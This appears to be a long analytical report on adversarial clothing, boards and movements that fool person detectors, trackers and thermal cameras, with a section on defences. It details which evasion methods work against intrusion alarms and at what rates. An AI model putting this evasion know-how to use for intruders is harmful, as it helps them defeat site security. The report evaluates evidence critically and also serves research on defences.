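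1 − overlap between the predicted box and the detected box

Some trackers also compare appearance, such as the colour of a coat.

According to *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough* (2019), a tracker keeps a track for a set number of frames after the last detection, so a person the detector briefly misses can reappear under the same track number. In the 2020 conference version, Jia and colleagues found that an attack on the detector alone must succeed in more than 98% of cases to affect the tracking results. *Physical ID-Transfer Attacks against Multi-Object Tracking via Adversarial Trajectory* (Wang, Man and colleagues, 2025) cites this requirement as 98% over 60 consecutive frames and adds that no attack on a detector has reached it.

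Staying undetected continuously is harder than evading detection in a single frame. If frames are independent, a garment that works in 98% of them has a 30% chance of hiding its wearer for 60 frames in a row. At 93%, the best rate for a shirt in the 2022 camera tests, the chance is about 1%. Both chances would be higher if results were correlated between frames.

But the 98% requirement matters mainly for someone the system is already tracking. Trackers also wait for a minimum number of detections before they start a track, which helps an intruder who enters the view wearing the pattern. Suppose a track starts after three detections in a row, detections are independent between frames, and the alarm responds only to tracks. A person detected in 90% of frames has a 73% chance of starting a track within the first three frames, while a wearer detected in 10% of frames has about a 24% chance of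 starting one within 300 frames. Tracking therefore makes it harder for a person to disappear in the middle of a scene, but it can help someone who wears the pattern from the start avoid setting off the alarm.

### Attacks on the tracker itself

Because hiding every box is hard, researchers have looked for ways to make the tracker link boxes incorrectly. In driving footage, Jia and colleagues (2020) removed the correct box around an object and placed a false one next to it, which gave the track a false speed and direction. Attacking three frames on average gave a success rate of nearly 100%, compared with at most 25% for attacks aimed only at the detector. Even after the attack ends and the detector works correctly again, the misdirected track remains until its time limit, and the real object must be detected enough times to start a new one.

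In *Tracklet-Switch Adversarial Attack against Pedestrian Multi-Object Tracking Trackers*, Lin, Chen and colleagues (2021) reported a success rate above 95% after changing only four frames on average. The trackers then failed to follow their targets correctly in later frames. In *F&F Attack*, Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2023) combined missed and false detections. Wang and colleagues say this attack erases the true box and surrounds the person with false ones, so the tracker gives the person a new number when the true box returns. They add that it does not work well against advanced trackers that also compare appearance.

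All three attacks alter the video data, so they show that trackers have a weakness, but not that a person in front of the camera can exploit it.

#### A printed board

In *PapMOT*, Long, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tested the attack in front of a camera, using patterns printed on foam boards half a metre wide. The detector draws an extra box around the pattern, overlapping the person's own box, and the tracker may assign the person's tracking number to the false box.

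In a test with one pedestrian, the number the tracker assigned to that person changed within 30 frames, or one second at a common video speed. When someone carrying a board walked past another pedestrian, the tracker gave the carrier two numbers. A stationary board could also change the number of a person who walked behind it. Plain white and black boards, and one with an ordinary picture, did not affect the tracking, so covering part of the body was not enough to change the number.

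These camera tests are demonstrations, and Long and colleagues give no success rate for them. The effective distance was 0.8 to 4.1 metres, depending on the pattern, and the board generally had to face the camera to within about 15 degrees. Few fence cameras would view an intruder from that distance and angle.

Their tests on stored video provide a more useful comparison. On one set of pedestrian videos, the new pattern scored 79.5 on a measure of identity switches, while a patch of the 2019 type scored 7.4. But the 2019 patch scored 61.4 on a measure that combines losses in detection and tracking. A pattern can therefore damage detection badly without causing many identity switches.

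#### An attack without a pattern

The attack by Wang and colleagues exploits a common assumption in trackers that people keep moving at a steady speed. If someone changes speed abruptly near another pedestrian, the tracker may match its predictions for the two to the wrong people. The attack involves no printed pattern and no change to the picture.

Suppose the predicted boxes overlap the correct people by 0.3 and 0.4, for a total cost of 1.3. If they overlap the wrong people by 0.5 and 0.4, the total cost is 1.1, so the software swaps the two people's numbers even though the detector has found both people correctly.

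In simulated surveillance scenes, a computer-controlled walker caused lasting swaps in every trial against the tracker the researchers had designed the attack for. Against five other trackers, the success rate was 74% to 93%. No swaps occurred without an attack. A human pedestrian would struggle to match these results, because the walker could calculate its movements in real time and the simulation supplied perfect bounding boxes.

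The researchers then filmed real people from a rooftop, with 40 attempts at each of two simple manoeuvres. On four of the six trackers, 22.5% to 45% of attacks transferred a tracking number from one person to the other, compared with 6% to 14% when people crossed paths without an attack. A fifth tracker failed in about 5% to 6% of attacks, and the sixth, StrongSORT, in none. The choice of tracker can therefore make a large difference even with the same camera and detector.

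#### Lost people and confused identities

| Study | What the attacker changes | Setting | Length of the attack or effect | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jia and colleagues | Video data | Driving footage | Three attacked frames on average; the error outlasts them | Misdirected or delayed track |
| Lin and colleagues | Video data | Pedestrian videos | Four attacked frames on average; later frames also affected | Wrong identity |
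| Zhou and colleagues | Video data | Stored videos | New number remains after the true box returns | Wrong identity |
| Long and colleagues | A printed board | Stored videos and camera demonstrations | Number changes within 30 frames in one demonstration | Extra box and changed identity |
| Wang and colleagues | The attacker's movement | Simulation and rooftop camera | Swap persists in the simulation | Two people exchange identities, or one takes the other's |

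In the two physical attacks, the detector generally still finds a person, so an alarm at an empty fence would sound whatever identity number the tracker gives the intruder. Changing identities is more useful against a system that measures how long somebody stays. If an alert requires five minutes of loitering and the tracker assigns a new number every minute, the timer never reaches five. A swap could also make an operator follow the wrong person on a map, although someone watching the video might notice. A single person near a fence is easier to track, because there is no one to swap identities with.

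### How a thermal camera sees people

A thermal camera measures infrared radiation that surfaces emit because they are warm. It needs no lamp, unlike many ordinary night-vision cameras, which light the scene with near-infrared and record the reflection. The power that a surface emits per square metre is

*M* = *ε* · *σ* · *T*⁴

where *T* is the temperature above absolute zero, *σ* is a physical constant, and *ε*, the emissivity, describes how well the surface emits heat on a scale from 0 to 1. With equal emissivity, clothing at 30 °C emits roughly a fifth more than a wall at 15 °C. The camera turns that difference into a bright human shape.

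Red and blue ink on the same shirt normally have nearly the same temperature and emit heat about equally well, so the print disappears from the thermal picture. Strong sunlight can heat dark areas more than light ones, but the faint pattern this leaves differs from the one the designer computed. To affect a thermal detector deliberately, the wearer has to change the temperature or emissivity of parts of the clothing.

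Kim, Yu and Ro (2023), in *Multispectral Invisible Coating*, explain that skin and fabric have high emissivity, while polished metals have low. A metal-coated surface can therefore look cold even when it is as warm as the cloth around it. Insulation instead keeps body heat from reaching the outside of the garment.

### From small bulbs to insulated coats

Early attacks on thermal detection added heat. In 2021, a group at Tsinghua University fooled the YOLOv3 detector with a board of small bulbs that appeared as bright spots in the thermal image. Later designs by this and other groups included clothes with carbon heaters and wearable warming or cooling elements.

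In *Infrared Invisible Clothing*, Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2022) used a computed pattern of insulation that lowered YOLOv3's average precision by 64.6%. A random pattern lowered it by 28.3%, and completely insulated clothing by 22.8%. Hiding all the body heat worked less well than hiding some of it in the right places. One likely reason is that a fully insulated person still has a recognisable outline.

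The 2022 garment was hard to use covertly because its insulating pieces were on the outside and looked strange. It also took seven people 15 days to make. Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Adversarial Examples for Person Detectors in Thermal Images*, moved the insulation to the inside of an ordinary-looking coat. They used a three-dimensional computer model of a clothed person to decide where to put the pieces so that the pattern would work from every side.

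Their main test is stronger than most of the visible-light tests because it includes two controls, ordinary clothing and randomly placed insulation. The researchers recorded 100 videos, half of them indoors, in which eight volunteers turned on the spot three, five or seven metres from a thermal camera. They took 6,000 images from these videos, 2,000 for each control and 2,000 for the computed pattern. The table gives the share of people that the newer YOLOv9 missed.

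| Clothing | Computer simulation | Indoors | Outdoors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 4.65% | 7.12% | 8.38% |
| Random insulation | 38.19% | 26.53% | 23.03% |
| Computed pattern | 86.38% | 80.11% | 76.85% |

The comparison with random insulation shows that the placement matters, but the results don't show how often an alarm would fail. If the detector missed the person in 80% of frames, independently in each frame, the one-detection alarm would sound within ten frames 89% of the time, and the five-detection alarm 3% of the time.

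In a separate test with volunteers facing the camera, the pattern worked in more than 78% of images at distances from three to eight metres, but its effect fell quickly beyond that. It also worked in at least 74% of images in sunny, cloudy and foggy conditions. When standing volunteers crossed their arms, the success rate fell from 81% to 61% because their arms covered part of the pattern. Hot weather may help the defender, because above about 30 °C the insulated areas approach body temperature and the pattern becomes less distinct.

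The researchers had full access to YOLOv9 and had trained it further on thermal images. The same coat evaded YOLOv8 in 50% of images but DINO, a transformer-based detector, in only 19%. Random insulation evaded YOLOv9 more often than that, so the computed pattern may have added little against DINO. Another coat, designed using three detectors, raised the rates to 68% against YOLOv8 and 57% against DINO. An attacker who does not know which detector a camera uses can therefore improve the odds by designing for several, but that takes more work.

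The detection threshold was 0.7. Zhu, Huang and colleagues also found in simulation that the attack worked less often at lower thresholds. Lowering the threshold is easier for a site with few warm objects in view than for one surrounded by animals and car engines.

### Visible and thermal cameras together

In daylight, a person in the insulated coat looks like anyone else in a coat, so a visible-light detector should still find them. Whether a second sensor helps depends on how the system combines the two.

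Suppose an ordinary camera and a thermal camera each miss 10% of people in ordinary clothes, and a coat raises the thermal miss rate to 80%. If either sensor can trigger the alarm and misses are independent, the system misses 8% of the people wearing the coat. If both must detect the person, it misses 82%. An owner who requires agreement to reduce false alarms therefore lets an attacker succeed by fooling either sensor. In complete darkness, an ordinary camera without a lamp adds almost no protection to the thermal camera.

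Some systems feed both pictures into one neural network instead of running two detectors. Kim and colleagues attacked such a network with full access to it. They used 3,000 pairs of surveillance images, half from daytime and half from night, and a separate set of driving images. The table shows the network's average precision on the test images from each set, so lower values mean a stronger attack.

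| Attack on stored images | Surveillance | Driving |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.4% | 76.3% |
| Visible picture only | 83.2% | 68.9% |
| Thermal picture only | 80.9% | 64.7% |
| Earlier design with the two patterns side by side | 63.8% | 56.3% |
| Both patterns on the same area | 12.1% | 19.5% |

On the surveillance images, attacking one sensor lowered average precision by only 11 to 14 points because the other sensor compensated well. Attacking both lowered it by 82 points.

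Kim and colleagues then made a suit from fabric printed with the visible pattern, and attached transparent, heat-reflecting film to produce the thermal one. They filmed it in 30 videos with 5,400 frames, at distances of six to twelve metres, with the wearer turning at 6.5 metres. Their example pictures show the network detecting a companion in plain clothes but missing the wearer. However, they report the suit's success rates only as a chart and give no miss rate for plain clothes in those videos, so the suit's real effect is less certain than the table's figures for stored images.

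Wei, Huang and colleagues (2023) found a simpler design in *Unified Adversarial Patch for Cross-modal Attacks in the Physical World*. They used a single piece of white insulating material and computed its outline instead of a coloured print. The patch appears as a white shape to an ordinary camera and as a cold shape of the same form to a thermal camera. The attack counts as a success only if a visible-light detector and a thermal detector both miss the person, which is the right standard for a site where either sensor can raise the alarm.

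The extended paper, *Unified Adversarial Patch for Visible-Infrared Cross-modal Attacks in the Physical World* (2023), reports that the patches performed well at various angles and distances, in various postures and in different scenes. It also claims to be the first work to evade visible and infrared detectors at the same time in the physical world. However, Kim and colleagues credit a patch from 2022 with the first physical attack on a multispectral detector. Both claims may be defensible, because the first concerns two separate detectors and the second concerns a single network that uses both visible and infrared images.

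A newer garment can hide the pattern until the wearer needs it. In *Thermally Activated Dual-Modal Adversarial Clothing against AI Surveillance Systems* (2025), Long, Jiang and colleagues describe black clothing with a heating layer. Heating turns the outer layer transparent and reveals a pattern meant to affect both visible-light and thermal cameras. Their illustrations show detectors finding the wearer before activation and performing worse afterwards. Before activation, a guard at the entrance might see only black clothes. The change happens above 30 °C, so a hot day could perhaps reveal the pattern when the wearer doesn't want it to.

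#### Did the second sensor make the attack more expensive?

An ordinary printed shirt is not designed to affect a thermal camera. To evade both video and thermal sensors, an attacker needs special materials, a design that works on both and a way to test it on both. Buying a thermal camera for those tests adds to the cost.

For attackers with full access to the models, adding a second sensor mainly changed how the attack had to be designed. The film had to reproduce the thermal pattern with only three levels of heat, but ten levels would have improved the attack by less than five points. The unified patch is simpler still, with one material and one shape. According to Zhu, Huang and colleagues, the 2026 coat requires much less material than the 2022 garment and is easier to make.

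These studies do not establish how much a second sensor helps against an attacker who knows neither the models nor how the system combines them. That attacker has to guess more, and failing to fool either sensor can set off the alarm if the system accepts a detection from just one. Disagreement between the sensors can also be a warning sign.

### What a surveillance test should report

In their April 2026 survey, Dela Cruz and colleagues argue that tests should report whether the effect lasts over time, whether it works across sensors, how it changes with camera and distance, and whether someone could realistically wear or carry the attack. They arrange these demands in five stages, starting with stored images, then short-range camera tests, then tests at different distances and with different cameras. The last two stages cover tracking over many frames and combined visible and thermal systems,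 including clothing that the wearer can switch on. They conclude that most papers cover only the early stages, which fits the studies described here.

| Study | Comparison in the camera test | Distance | What it measured over time | Sensors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long and colleagues | White, black and ordinary picture boards | 0.5 to 10 m | Identity changes, shown as examples | Visible |
| Wang and colleagues | People crossing without an attack | Fixed rooftop camera | Transfers of identity | Visible |
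| Zhu, Huang and colleagues | Ordinary clothes and random insulation | 3 to 10 m | Misses in separate images | Thermal |
| Kim and colleagues | Companion in plain clothes, shown as examples | 6 to 12 m | Misses in separate frames | Visible and thermal |

No study in the table combines tracking with both sensors. The survey's stages also aren't strictly ordered by difficulty. The 2026 coat was tested with better controls than the suit that fooled both sensors, even though the suit belongs to a later stage. Identity tracking may be irrelevant to a fence-mounted thermal camera that raises an alarm after one detection.

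Some of the survey's examples are weaker evidence than their inclusion suggests. Dela Cruz and colleagues correctly present *PapMOT* as the work that brought printed patches to identity tracking, but its success was measured on stored video, and its camera tests are demonstrations. Although the survey covers physical attacks, two of its other tracking examples, *Tracklet-Switch* and *F&F Attack*, change the video data. Its table of attacks on paired sensors includes LLVIP, which is a research dataset of paired images, and omits the multispectral coating and the 2022 patch that preceded it.

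The survey's four demands do not include a comparison with ordinary clothes, although a miss rate means little without one. They also omit the figure a site owner needs most, the share of complete approaches in which the alarm sounds early enough for guards to respond. The thermal videos show why this omission matters. Zhu, Huang and colleagues report that the detector found the coat's wearer in about 20% of images, but not in how many recordings it found them at least once. That share could be anywhere from 20%, if the detections cluster in a few recordings, to close to 100%, if they are spread out.

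## Trials and demonstrations outside the laboratory

One trial did measure success over complete approaches, but it did not use computer-generated patterns. Eight US Marines tried to walk, roll or creep up to a person-detecting robot and touch it undetected.

### The Marines and the cardboard box

Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon policy analyst, tells the story in his book *Four Battlegrounds* (2023). The software came from Squad X, a programme of DARPA, the US military's research agency. DARPA's *Squad X* describes prototypes of autonomous systems, built partly from off-the-shelf technology, that make a small unit more aware of its surroundings.

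According to Business Insider's retelling of the passage, the Marines spent six days helping the DARPA team train the system, then devised a game to test it, with the robot in the middle of a traffic circle. Two Marines somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box, and another walked along with branches taken from a fir tree. Hauptman (2023), in *Marines Outwitted an AI Security Camera by Hiding in a Cardboard Box*, writes that the Marines needed only a day to work out how to beat the system.

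According to HotHardware's *Marines Fooled A DARPA Robot With A Hilarious Metal Gear Solid Trick*, the engineers had trained the algorithm to detect humans walking. A somersaulting man is in full view but doesn't look like the training examples, while the box covers the body and leaves almost nothing to recognise. Training on more varied movements should help with somersaults, but would help much less with the box.

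The distance makes the result more impressive than a single missed frame. At one metre a second, 300 metres of somersaults takes five minutes, or 3,000 frames at ten frames a second. If the robot could see the pair all the way, one detection was enough to end their attempt, and each frame had even a 0.1% independent chance of producing one, they would have had only a 5% chance of reaching the robot. The software therefore probably missed them repeatedly because they were somersaulting, rather than by chance, and an intruder needs this kind of repeated failure to stay undetected.

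The story is an anecdote that Scharre had from a source HotHardware calls only "Phil", and it comes with no detection rate for Marines walking up normally. Unlike a burglar, the Marines had also spent six days watching what the model learned, so they knew what kind of examples it had seen, though they didn't need its code or its scores. One game with a prototype is weak evidence for Futurism's description of their tricks as a workaround to billions of dollars of investment.

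The game does show how little effort evasion can take when no person checks the picture. A guard would have noticed a moving box at once, and a simple motion sensor might have reacted to it too. Using the box was still an evasion attack, and anyone who tests a site only with patterned shirts would overlook it.

### A prize-winning coat on campus cameras

InvisDefense, a coat from Wuhan University in China, uses a computed pattern. VICE World News (2022) reports that four graduate students developed it and tested it on campus security cameras, where it reduced the accuracy of pedestrian detection by 57%. It won a first prize in the Huawei Cup, a cybersecurity contest that Huawei supports.

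The test used real security cameras, which makes it more relevant to a site owner than a webcam demonstration. But the reported 57% fall in accuracy comes from the students who designed the coat, and it is hard to interpret. If the software normally detects 90% of pedestrians, a fall of 57 percentage points would leave 33%, while a relative fall of 57% would leave about 39%. Either way, the cameras would still have detected the wearer in about a third of cases or more. "Accuracy" may also include false alarms, which the coat would hardly affect.

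The percentage also depends on which detector the cameras ran, so the same coat could work much better or much worse against another university's cameras.

The coat relies on its print by day. The South China Morning Post's *How Chinese students came up with an ‘invisibility cloak’* reports the team's claim that the coat gives off unusual heat signals at night. These signals may affect a thermal camera, but they would hardly show in the near-infrared picture from an ordinary night-vision camera. Results from ordinary security cameras therefore don't show how well the heating works against thermal cameras.

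Silicon UK's *Chinese Students Invent AI ‘Invisibility Cloak’* describes the garment as plain-looking and cheap. If it does look plain, it would attract less attention than the early shirts.

### Digital Camouflage and the YOLO detector

Simon Weckert's Digital Camouflage shirt has blurry green and pink shapes. Weckert designed it to evade YOLO because many cameras run some version of that detector. He told Koebler that he began with a random pattern, checked YOLO's confidence score for a person, changed the pattern slightly and checked again.

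Koebler tested the shirt himself. On a large screen showing the camera feed, the software drew a green box labelled "PERSON" around him. The box disappeared when he held the shirt in front of his body, came back when he took it away, and disappeared again when he put it back.

Going back and forth like this is a useful comparison because the person, the camera and presumably the light stayed the same. Holding up an ordinary shirt the same way would have made the comparison stronger, because any cloth hides part of the body. Koebler also held the shirt instead of wearing it, which keeps the pattern flatter and facing the lens.

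A second journalist got the same result. Gizmodo's *Trend Alert* describes running a similar detector in a web browser, apparently on a picture of the shirt. The software drew boxes around people far in the background but not around the man in front, so the detector was still working. The miss is striking because nearby people are usually easier to detect than distant ones. Neither journalist counted successes over many attempts, so the two reports confirm that the shirt can work but don't show how often it does.

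Neither journalist names the version of YOLO, although the *AdvSerial* tests showed that it matters a great deal. Weckert told Koebler that he plans to make a new pattern for each new version. A buyer who wants protection from a particular camera would have to know how old its software is, which is impossible to tell from the street. Cameras that never receive a new model are the most vulnerable, since an old pattern may keep working against them for years.

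Weckert believes the shirt works because its strong colour changes set off large responses in the first layers of the network, and its overlapping shapes break up the outline of the body, so the detector can't put the parts together (PetaPixel, *This Hawaiian Shirt Tricks AI Surveillance Cameras Into Thinking You’re Not Human*). This may be true, but a demonstration with one shirt can't confirm it. A better test would compare the shirt with one that has the same colours and shapes in a different arrangement, as Wu and colleagues did when they turned their poster upside down.

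Weckert makes no such claim for the police cameras at Kottbusser Tor, because he doesn't know what software they run.

### noRecognition's 31.7 million simulated trials

Bill Swearingen, a cybersecurity specialist in Kansas City, took a similar idea much further with his project noRecognition. When Wilmore visited him in June, Swearingen was working mostly in simulation with ten models and hoped to reach real-world demonstrations by August (Wilmore, 2026, *No Recognition*). A local start-up programme had given him computing power that cut the expected running time from about seven years to three months.

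His software starts with pictures of people in plain clothes, replaces the clothing with a generated pattern and runs the models again. Sometimes a model still detects the person but not the face, and sometimes it misses the person entirely. Only missing the person entirely would get somebody past an intruder alarm, although the project also covers face detection and face recognition.

By August the project had run 31.7 million digital tests, according to Fast Company Middle East's *AI security cameras are everywhere. Can these garments scramble them all?* (2026). That total measures how extensively the software searched for a good pattern, and isn't evidence that anyone was tested walking past a camera.

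The Italian site Assodigitale and the newsletter article *Anti-Surveillance Tech Is Coming as the Demand for Anti-AI Detection Increases* give more detailed second-hand accounts of the figures on the project's website. According to both, the scores come from simulated printing and filming. Assodigitale adds that Swearingen had full access to the models' weights. The project had expanded to eleven targets, including a detector taken from a real surveillance camera. Against that detector, the best pattern made the software miss the person in 148 of 240 cases, or 61.7%. Against YOLOv5, an older public detector, the figure was 90%.

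The detector from the installed camera is probably closest to what an intruder would face. The pattern did clearly worse on it than on the public model, even with full access to the detector and without being printed or filmed. If printing and filming lowered the rate by 17 percentage points, as they did for the T-shirt that Xu and colleagues tested on YOLOv2, it would fall from 62% to about 45%, although the drop may be larger or smaller for this pattern and detector.

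#### What 148 out of 240 is worth

With 240 independent cases, the 61.7% success rate has a margin of error of about six percentage points either way. The larger problem is that this was the best result of a long search. If a thousand patterns all had a true success rate of 55%, the best of them would probably score about 65% on 240 images by luck. The 61.7% is a fair estimate only if the 240 images were not used to choose the pattern. If they were, Swearingen would need to test the pattern again on new images.

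Even if the figure is accurate, the protection is modest for anyone who has to cross a camera's whole field of view, because the detector still finds the person in 38% of images. If frames were independent, an alarm that needs only one detection in ten frames would sound 99% of the time, though a stricter rule would help the wearer.

The project's tests have two strengths. They compare every pattern with a plain black panel of the same size, so a large print gets no credit for merely covering the body. According to Assodigitale, they also used a demanding threshold of 0.25, well below the 0.7 used for the insulated thermal coat. In one example on the website, the detector detects a person in an ordinary T-shirt with a confidence of 0.89 but misses the same person in a printed garment, so the score must have dropped by more than 0.6.

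#### Eleven models and one garment

TechSpot's *A cybersecurity researcher covered a Toyota in an AI-generated pattern* (2026) reports that the project has patterns that can defeat all eleven algorithms. The newsletter article reports the project's statement that no single pattern defeats all eleven. Swearingen's explanation to Fast Company Middle East is consistent with both reports. He says that he has beaten every model he tested and is now looking for one pattern that works on many.

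Suppose an intruder had eleven shirts, each of which always defeated a different one of eleven detection models and none of the others. Against a camera running one of those models at random, a shirt picked blindly would work one time in eleven, and the intruder could not stand at the fence trying each shirt in turn. The actual patterns surely overlap more than this, but how many models each pattern defeats is more useful to know than how many models have been defeated by at least one pattern.

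The accounts also differ on what the eleven models are. TechSpot calls them open-source algorithms and says they include software used in systems associated with Flock, Axon and Clearview AI, American suppliers of licence plate readers, police body cameras and face recognition, respectively. The newsletter article calls them production models. An open-source detector may behave quite differently from a similar one that a manufacturer has retrained for a product, so defeating it is weaker evidence than defeating the product.

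Swearingen is already selling a neck gaiter, a T-shirt and a sweatshirt, with 50 of each, and every item has a pattern generated for its buyer. The unique patterns make it harder for camera makers to train their systems against the clothes, but they also mean that a successful test of one shirt doesn't establish that the next one works. He also keeps his strongest patterns off the internet to hinder this training, so outsiders can't test them. He could have them tested by an independent laboratory that agreed not to publish the designs.

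*Could a Pattern on Your Clothing Fool Facial Recognition?*, a newsletter article from the Shared Security Podcast, reports that his crowdfunding campaign had raised more than $130,000 by the end of August. The article recommends the project for publishing its failures, but notes that tests with real fabric, light and lenses are left for a later phase. Buyers are therefore paying for garments whose main published results come from simulation.

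### A wrapped Toyota at Def Con

The project held its first public test on 7 August 2026, during the Def Con hacking conference in Las Vegas. Swearingen and the car channel Donut Media covered a 2009 Toyota Yaris with one of his patterns and drove it past a Flock camera. "We proved it was effective," he told TechCrunch, as TechSpot reports. Assodigitale writes that, according to the project, the car did not set off an alert, though the system kept the video. It adds that the camera's alert logs have not been published.

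Without those logs, it is hard to interpret the missing alert. If the camera raises alerts only for cars on a wanted list, an ordinary Toyota would not have triggered one either. Better evidence would show whether the system created a searchable entry for the same Toyota with and without the wrap.

That comparison matters because such cameras make many errors anyway. According to Jalopnik's *How Camouflage Confuses Flock Cameras And Their Detection Algorithms*, Roseville, California, found that its Flock cameras read plates correctly only 29% of the time. Reading a plate is harder than detecting a car, and Roseville may be unusual. But if the cameras also missed a plain car seven times in ten, missing a wrapped car once would be little evidence that the wrap worked. Ten passes with the wrap and ten without would have been far more convincing, and would have taken an hour of driving.

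Even a perfect result would be weak evidence about evading person detection, because the software was looking for a vehicle. A car also has large panels that keep their shape, whereas a shirt folds with every step and leaves the head, arms and legs uncovered. The newsletter article reports that the wheels caused problems, which suggests that uncovered parts can make even a car detectable, and a T-shirt leaves a larger share of a person uncovered.

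### What each trial can establish

| Trial | Who ran it | What faced the software | Comparison | Published evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squad X robot | Marines working with the DARPA team | Eight Marines on a full approach | Training on people walking, but no rate given | A story in a book |
| InvisDefense | The student designers | A coat in front of campus cameras | A claimed reduction in accuracy | A percentage in the press |
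| Digital Camouflage | The designer, with a journalist taking part | A shirt held in front of a person | The same person without the shirt | A first-hand report with video |
| noRecognition, simulation | The designer | Edited pictures of people | Plain clothes and a black panel | Scores on the project's website |
| noRecognition, Def Con | The designer and Donut Media | A wrapped car | None reported | The designer's verdict |

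The people who made the garment or helped train the system ran all of these trials. Gizmodo's small check comes closest to an independent test. No one tested any of the computed patterns on the Marines' task, which was to start outside the camera's view and reach the target before the system raised an alert.

In *Adversarial Clothing Designed to Fool Facial Recognition Systems*, Schneier (2026), a well-known writer on security, recommends the subject to anyone looking for a PhD topic, which suggests that he also sees a gap here. A doctoral student could resolve much of the uncertainty by testing a dozen common cameras on a long driveway.

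### Why crimes of this kind would rarely come to light

None of these trials involved an offender. Asked about criminals, Swearingen told Wilmore that "they can already wear masks." That is a good reply to the worry that patterns will help people avoid identification, but a system can still detect a masked person and send an alert. The Marines' cardboard box is a better example of how criminals can already avoid detection.

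Some people may also use simple methods to avoid being tracked. A reader commenting on Schneier's post claims, without evidence, that young people in gangs move in tight groups, swap loose clothing and wear nearly identical padded jackets. Such tactics could confuse software that links people by coat colour, or an officer who later reviews the footage.

Researchers can test whether a computed pattern works much more easily than anyone can establish whether a burglar has worn one. Public catalogues of attack methods and case studies involving AI systems, such as MITRE ATLAS, can include only what somebody has recognised and reported. A successful intrusion could appear there only if the owner noticed it and still had footage. Someone would then have to watch the footage, suspect the clothing, confirm that it caused the detector to miss the intruder, and publish the finding.

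Suppose, with invented numbers, that owners notice 90% of such intrusions and have footage of half of those, and that somebody finds the intruder in 60% of that footage. Suppose also that the viewer suspects the clothing one time in ten, an expert confirms one suspicion in five, and one confirmed case in five becomes public. The public would then learn of about one successful intrusion in 900, and after a hundred of them there would still be a 90% chance that it had heard of none. Several of these steps must in fact be rare for most owners, since few people who see a burglar in a brightly patterned shirt would suspect that the pattern was meant to fool a neural network.

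It is difficult to confirm that a pattern on clothing caused a detector to miss an intruder. Detectors also miss people in ordinary clothes, so a strange shirt in the footage is not proof. To test the shirt's effect, an investigator would need the same software and settings, as well as the original footage, which the system may not have saved. The investigator could then run the frames again with the shirt digitally replaced by a plain one. If the detector found the intruder in most of them, the pattern probably caused the miss.

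In the web fraud case that NIST describes, investigators could find evasions because the detector had set aside low-confidence samples. A camera that discards every score below its threshold leaves investigators no such samples to review.

Failed attempts should leave more traces than successful ones, because the wearer sets off an alarm and is sometimes arrested. Suppose the pattern fails half the time, the police catch one in five of those wearers, and they recognise and report the clothing in one in ten arrests. Then 1% of attempts would become known this way. With a hundred attempts, there would be a 37% chance that no case was reported, but with a thousand attempts the chance would be close to zero. If there were really no reported cases, we would therefore have reason to doubt that thousands of burglars were trying such clothes, but not that dozens were.

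Garments aimed at the newest detectors have also been on sale only briefly. noRecognition released its first range, of 150 pieces of clothing, in August 2026. Most buyers probably want them for privacy, curiosity or protest, so few pieces are likely to have been worn in a burglary yet. A year or two without a known case would be better evidence that few people own such clothes than that the clothes don't work.

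## Defences and how well they have been tested

Intrusions by people wearing clothing patterned to evade detection would rarely be discovered, so owners of surveillance systems can't rely on incidents to show whether they need a defence. They have to rely on tests, but a defence that does well in one test often fails once attackers adapt to it.

### Training on attacked images

Ordinary training adjusts a model so that it makes as few errors as possible on its training pictures. Adversarial training attacks the model while it learns. For each picture, the software computes a change that makes the model's error as large as possible, then adjusts the model to give the right answer anyway. It repeats this with newly computed changes, because the old ones stop working as the model improves. The aim is to find the model with the lowest value of

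average over all pictures of [ largest error that any allowed change can cause ]

Adversarial training mainly teaches a model to resist the kinds of change that its designer includes in training. Most earlier work used faint changes to every pixel, which an intruder can't make. *PBCAT* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) adapted the method to patches and clothing.

Their software places a patch at a random position on about half of the labelled objects in each training picture. The position is random because the model could otherwise learn to infer an object's bounding box from the patch. The software divides the patch into 64 squares and keeps the half that most affect the model's error. It also adds faint noise to the whole picture, changing each pixel by at most 4 of 255 brightness levels.

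The noise was essential. A detector trained with patches alone had an average precision of 35.4% under a patch attack, no better than an undefended one (37.3%). Adding noise raised it to 72.8%, and choosing the most sensitive squares raised it to 77.6%. Larger training patches didn't solve the problem of patterned clothing. Li and colleagues suspect that a large patch destroys so much of the object that the model has little left to learn from.

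The paper compares its detector with others that use different defences, all based on Faster R-CNN except AD-YOLO. The attacker had full access to each detector and its defence. The figures are average precision, so higher values are better for the defender.

| Defence | Pedestrian photos, no attack | With a patch | Rendered people, no attack | In the 2022 texture | In a 2023 camouflage design |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
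| None | 96.2% | 37.3% | 86.4% | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| Segment and Complete | 96.2% | 57.1% | 85.4% | 0.3% | 0.6% |
| Jedi | 92.3% | 64.4% | 88.1% | 2.3% | 0.7% |
| AD-YOLO | 90.0% | 39.0% | 90.2% | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| Training on faint noise only | 95.9% | 56.1% | 92.5% | 30.5% | 39.6% |
| PBCAT | 95.4% | 77.6% | 92.5% | 60.2% | 56.4% |

PBCAT did best against every attack tested and lost less than one point of average precision on ordinary pedestrian photographs. However, average precision does not show what share of people an installed camera would detect or how many false alarms it would raise.

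The benefit also depended on the detector. With FCOS, a simpler design, PBCAT raised average precision under the patch attack only from 53.9% to 58.0%, and training on noise alone lowered it to 29.9%. With DN-DETR, a transformer-based detector, PBCAT reached 56.8% against the camouflage but only 16.8% against the 2022 texture. The comparison did not include a YOLO detector trained with PBCAT, although many cameras are thought to use YOLO.

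Li and colleagues argue that digital tests are sufficient because printed patterns usually work less well than digital ones. That is reasonable as far as the attack goes, but distance and poor light also make the detector's task harder. Their only check with real clothing used four videos from the earlier attack studies. The defended detector found the wearers in most frames, but the paper gives no detection rate. The garments were also made before the defence, so nobody had designed them to defeat it.

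One of the researchers, Xiaolin Hu, also worked on both clothing attacks in the table, so the test was not independent.

### Finding the pattern and covering it

Segment and Complete, a method from 2022, is designed to remove the patch before the detector processes the picture. A separate network first marks the pixels it classifies as part of a patch. An attacker may be able to make this network miss some pixels, so another step extends the marked area to a full patch shape. The software then blacks out that shape.

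In Li and colleagues' comparison, this defence raised average precision against the patch by about 20 points without lowering it on ordinary pedestrian photographs. They describe it as the best defence that does not retrain the detector, but their table gives a higher figure for Jedi, which also covers or suppresses suspicious areas.

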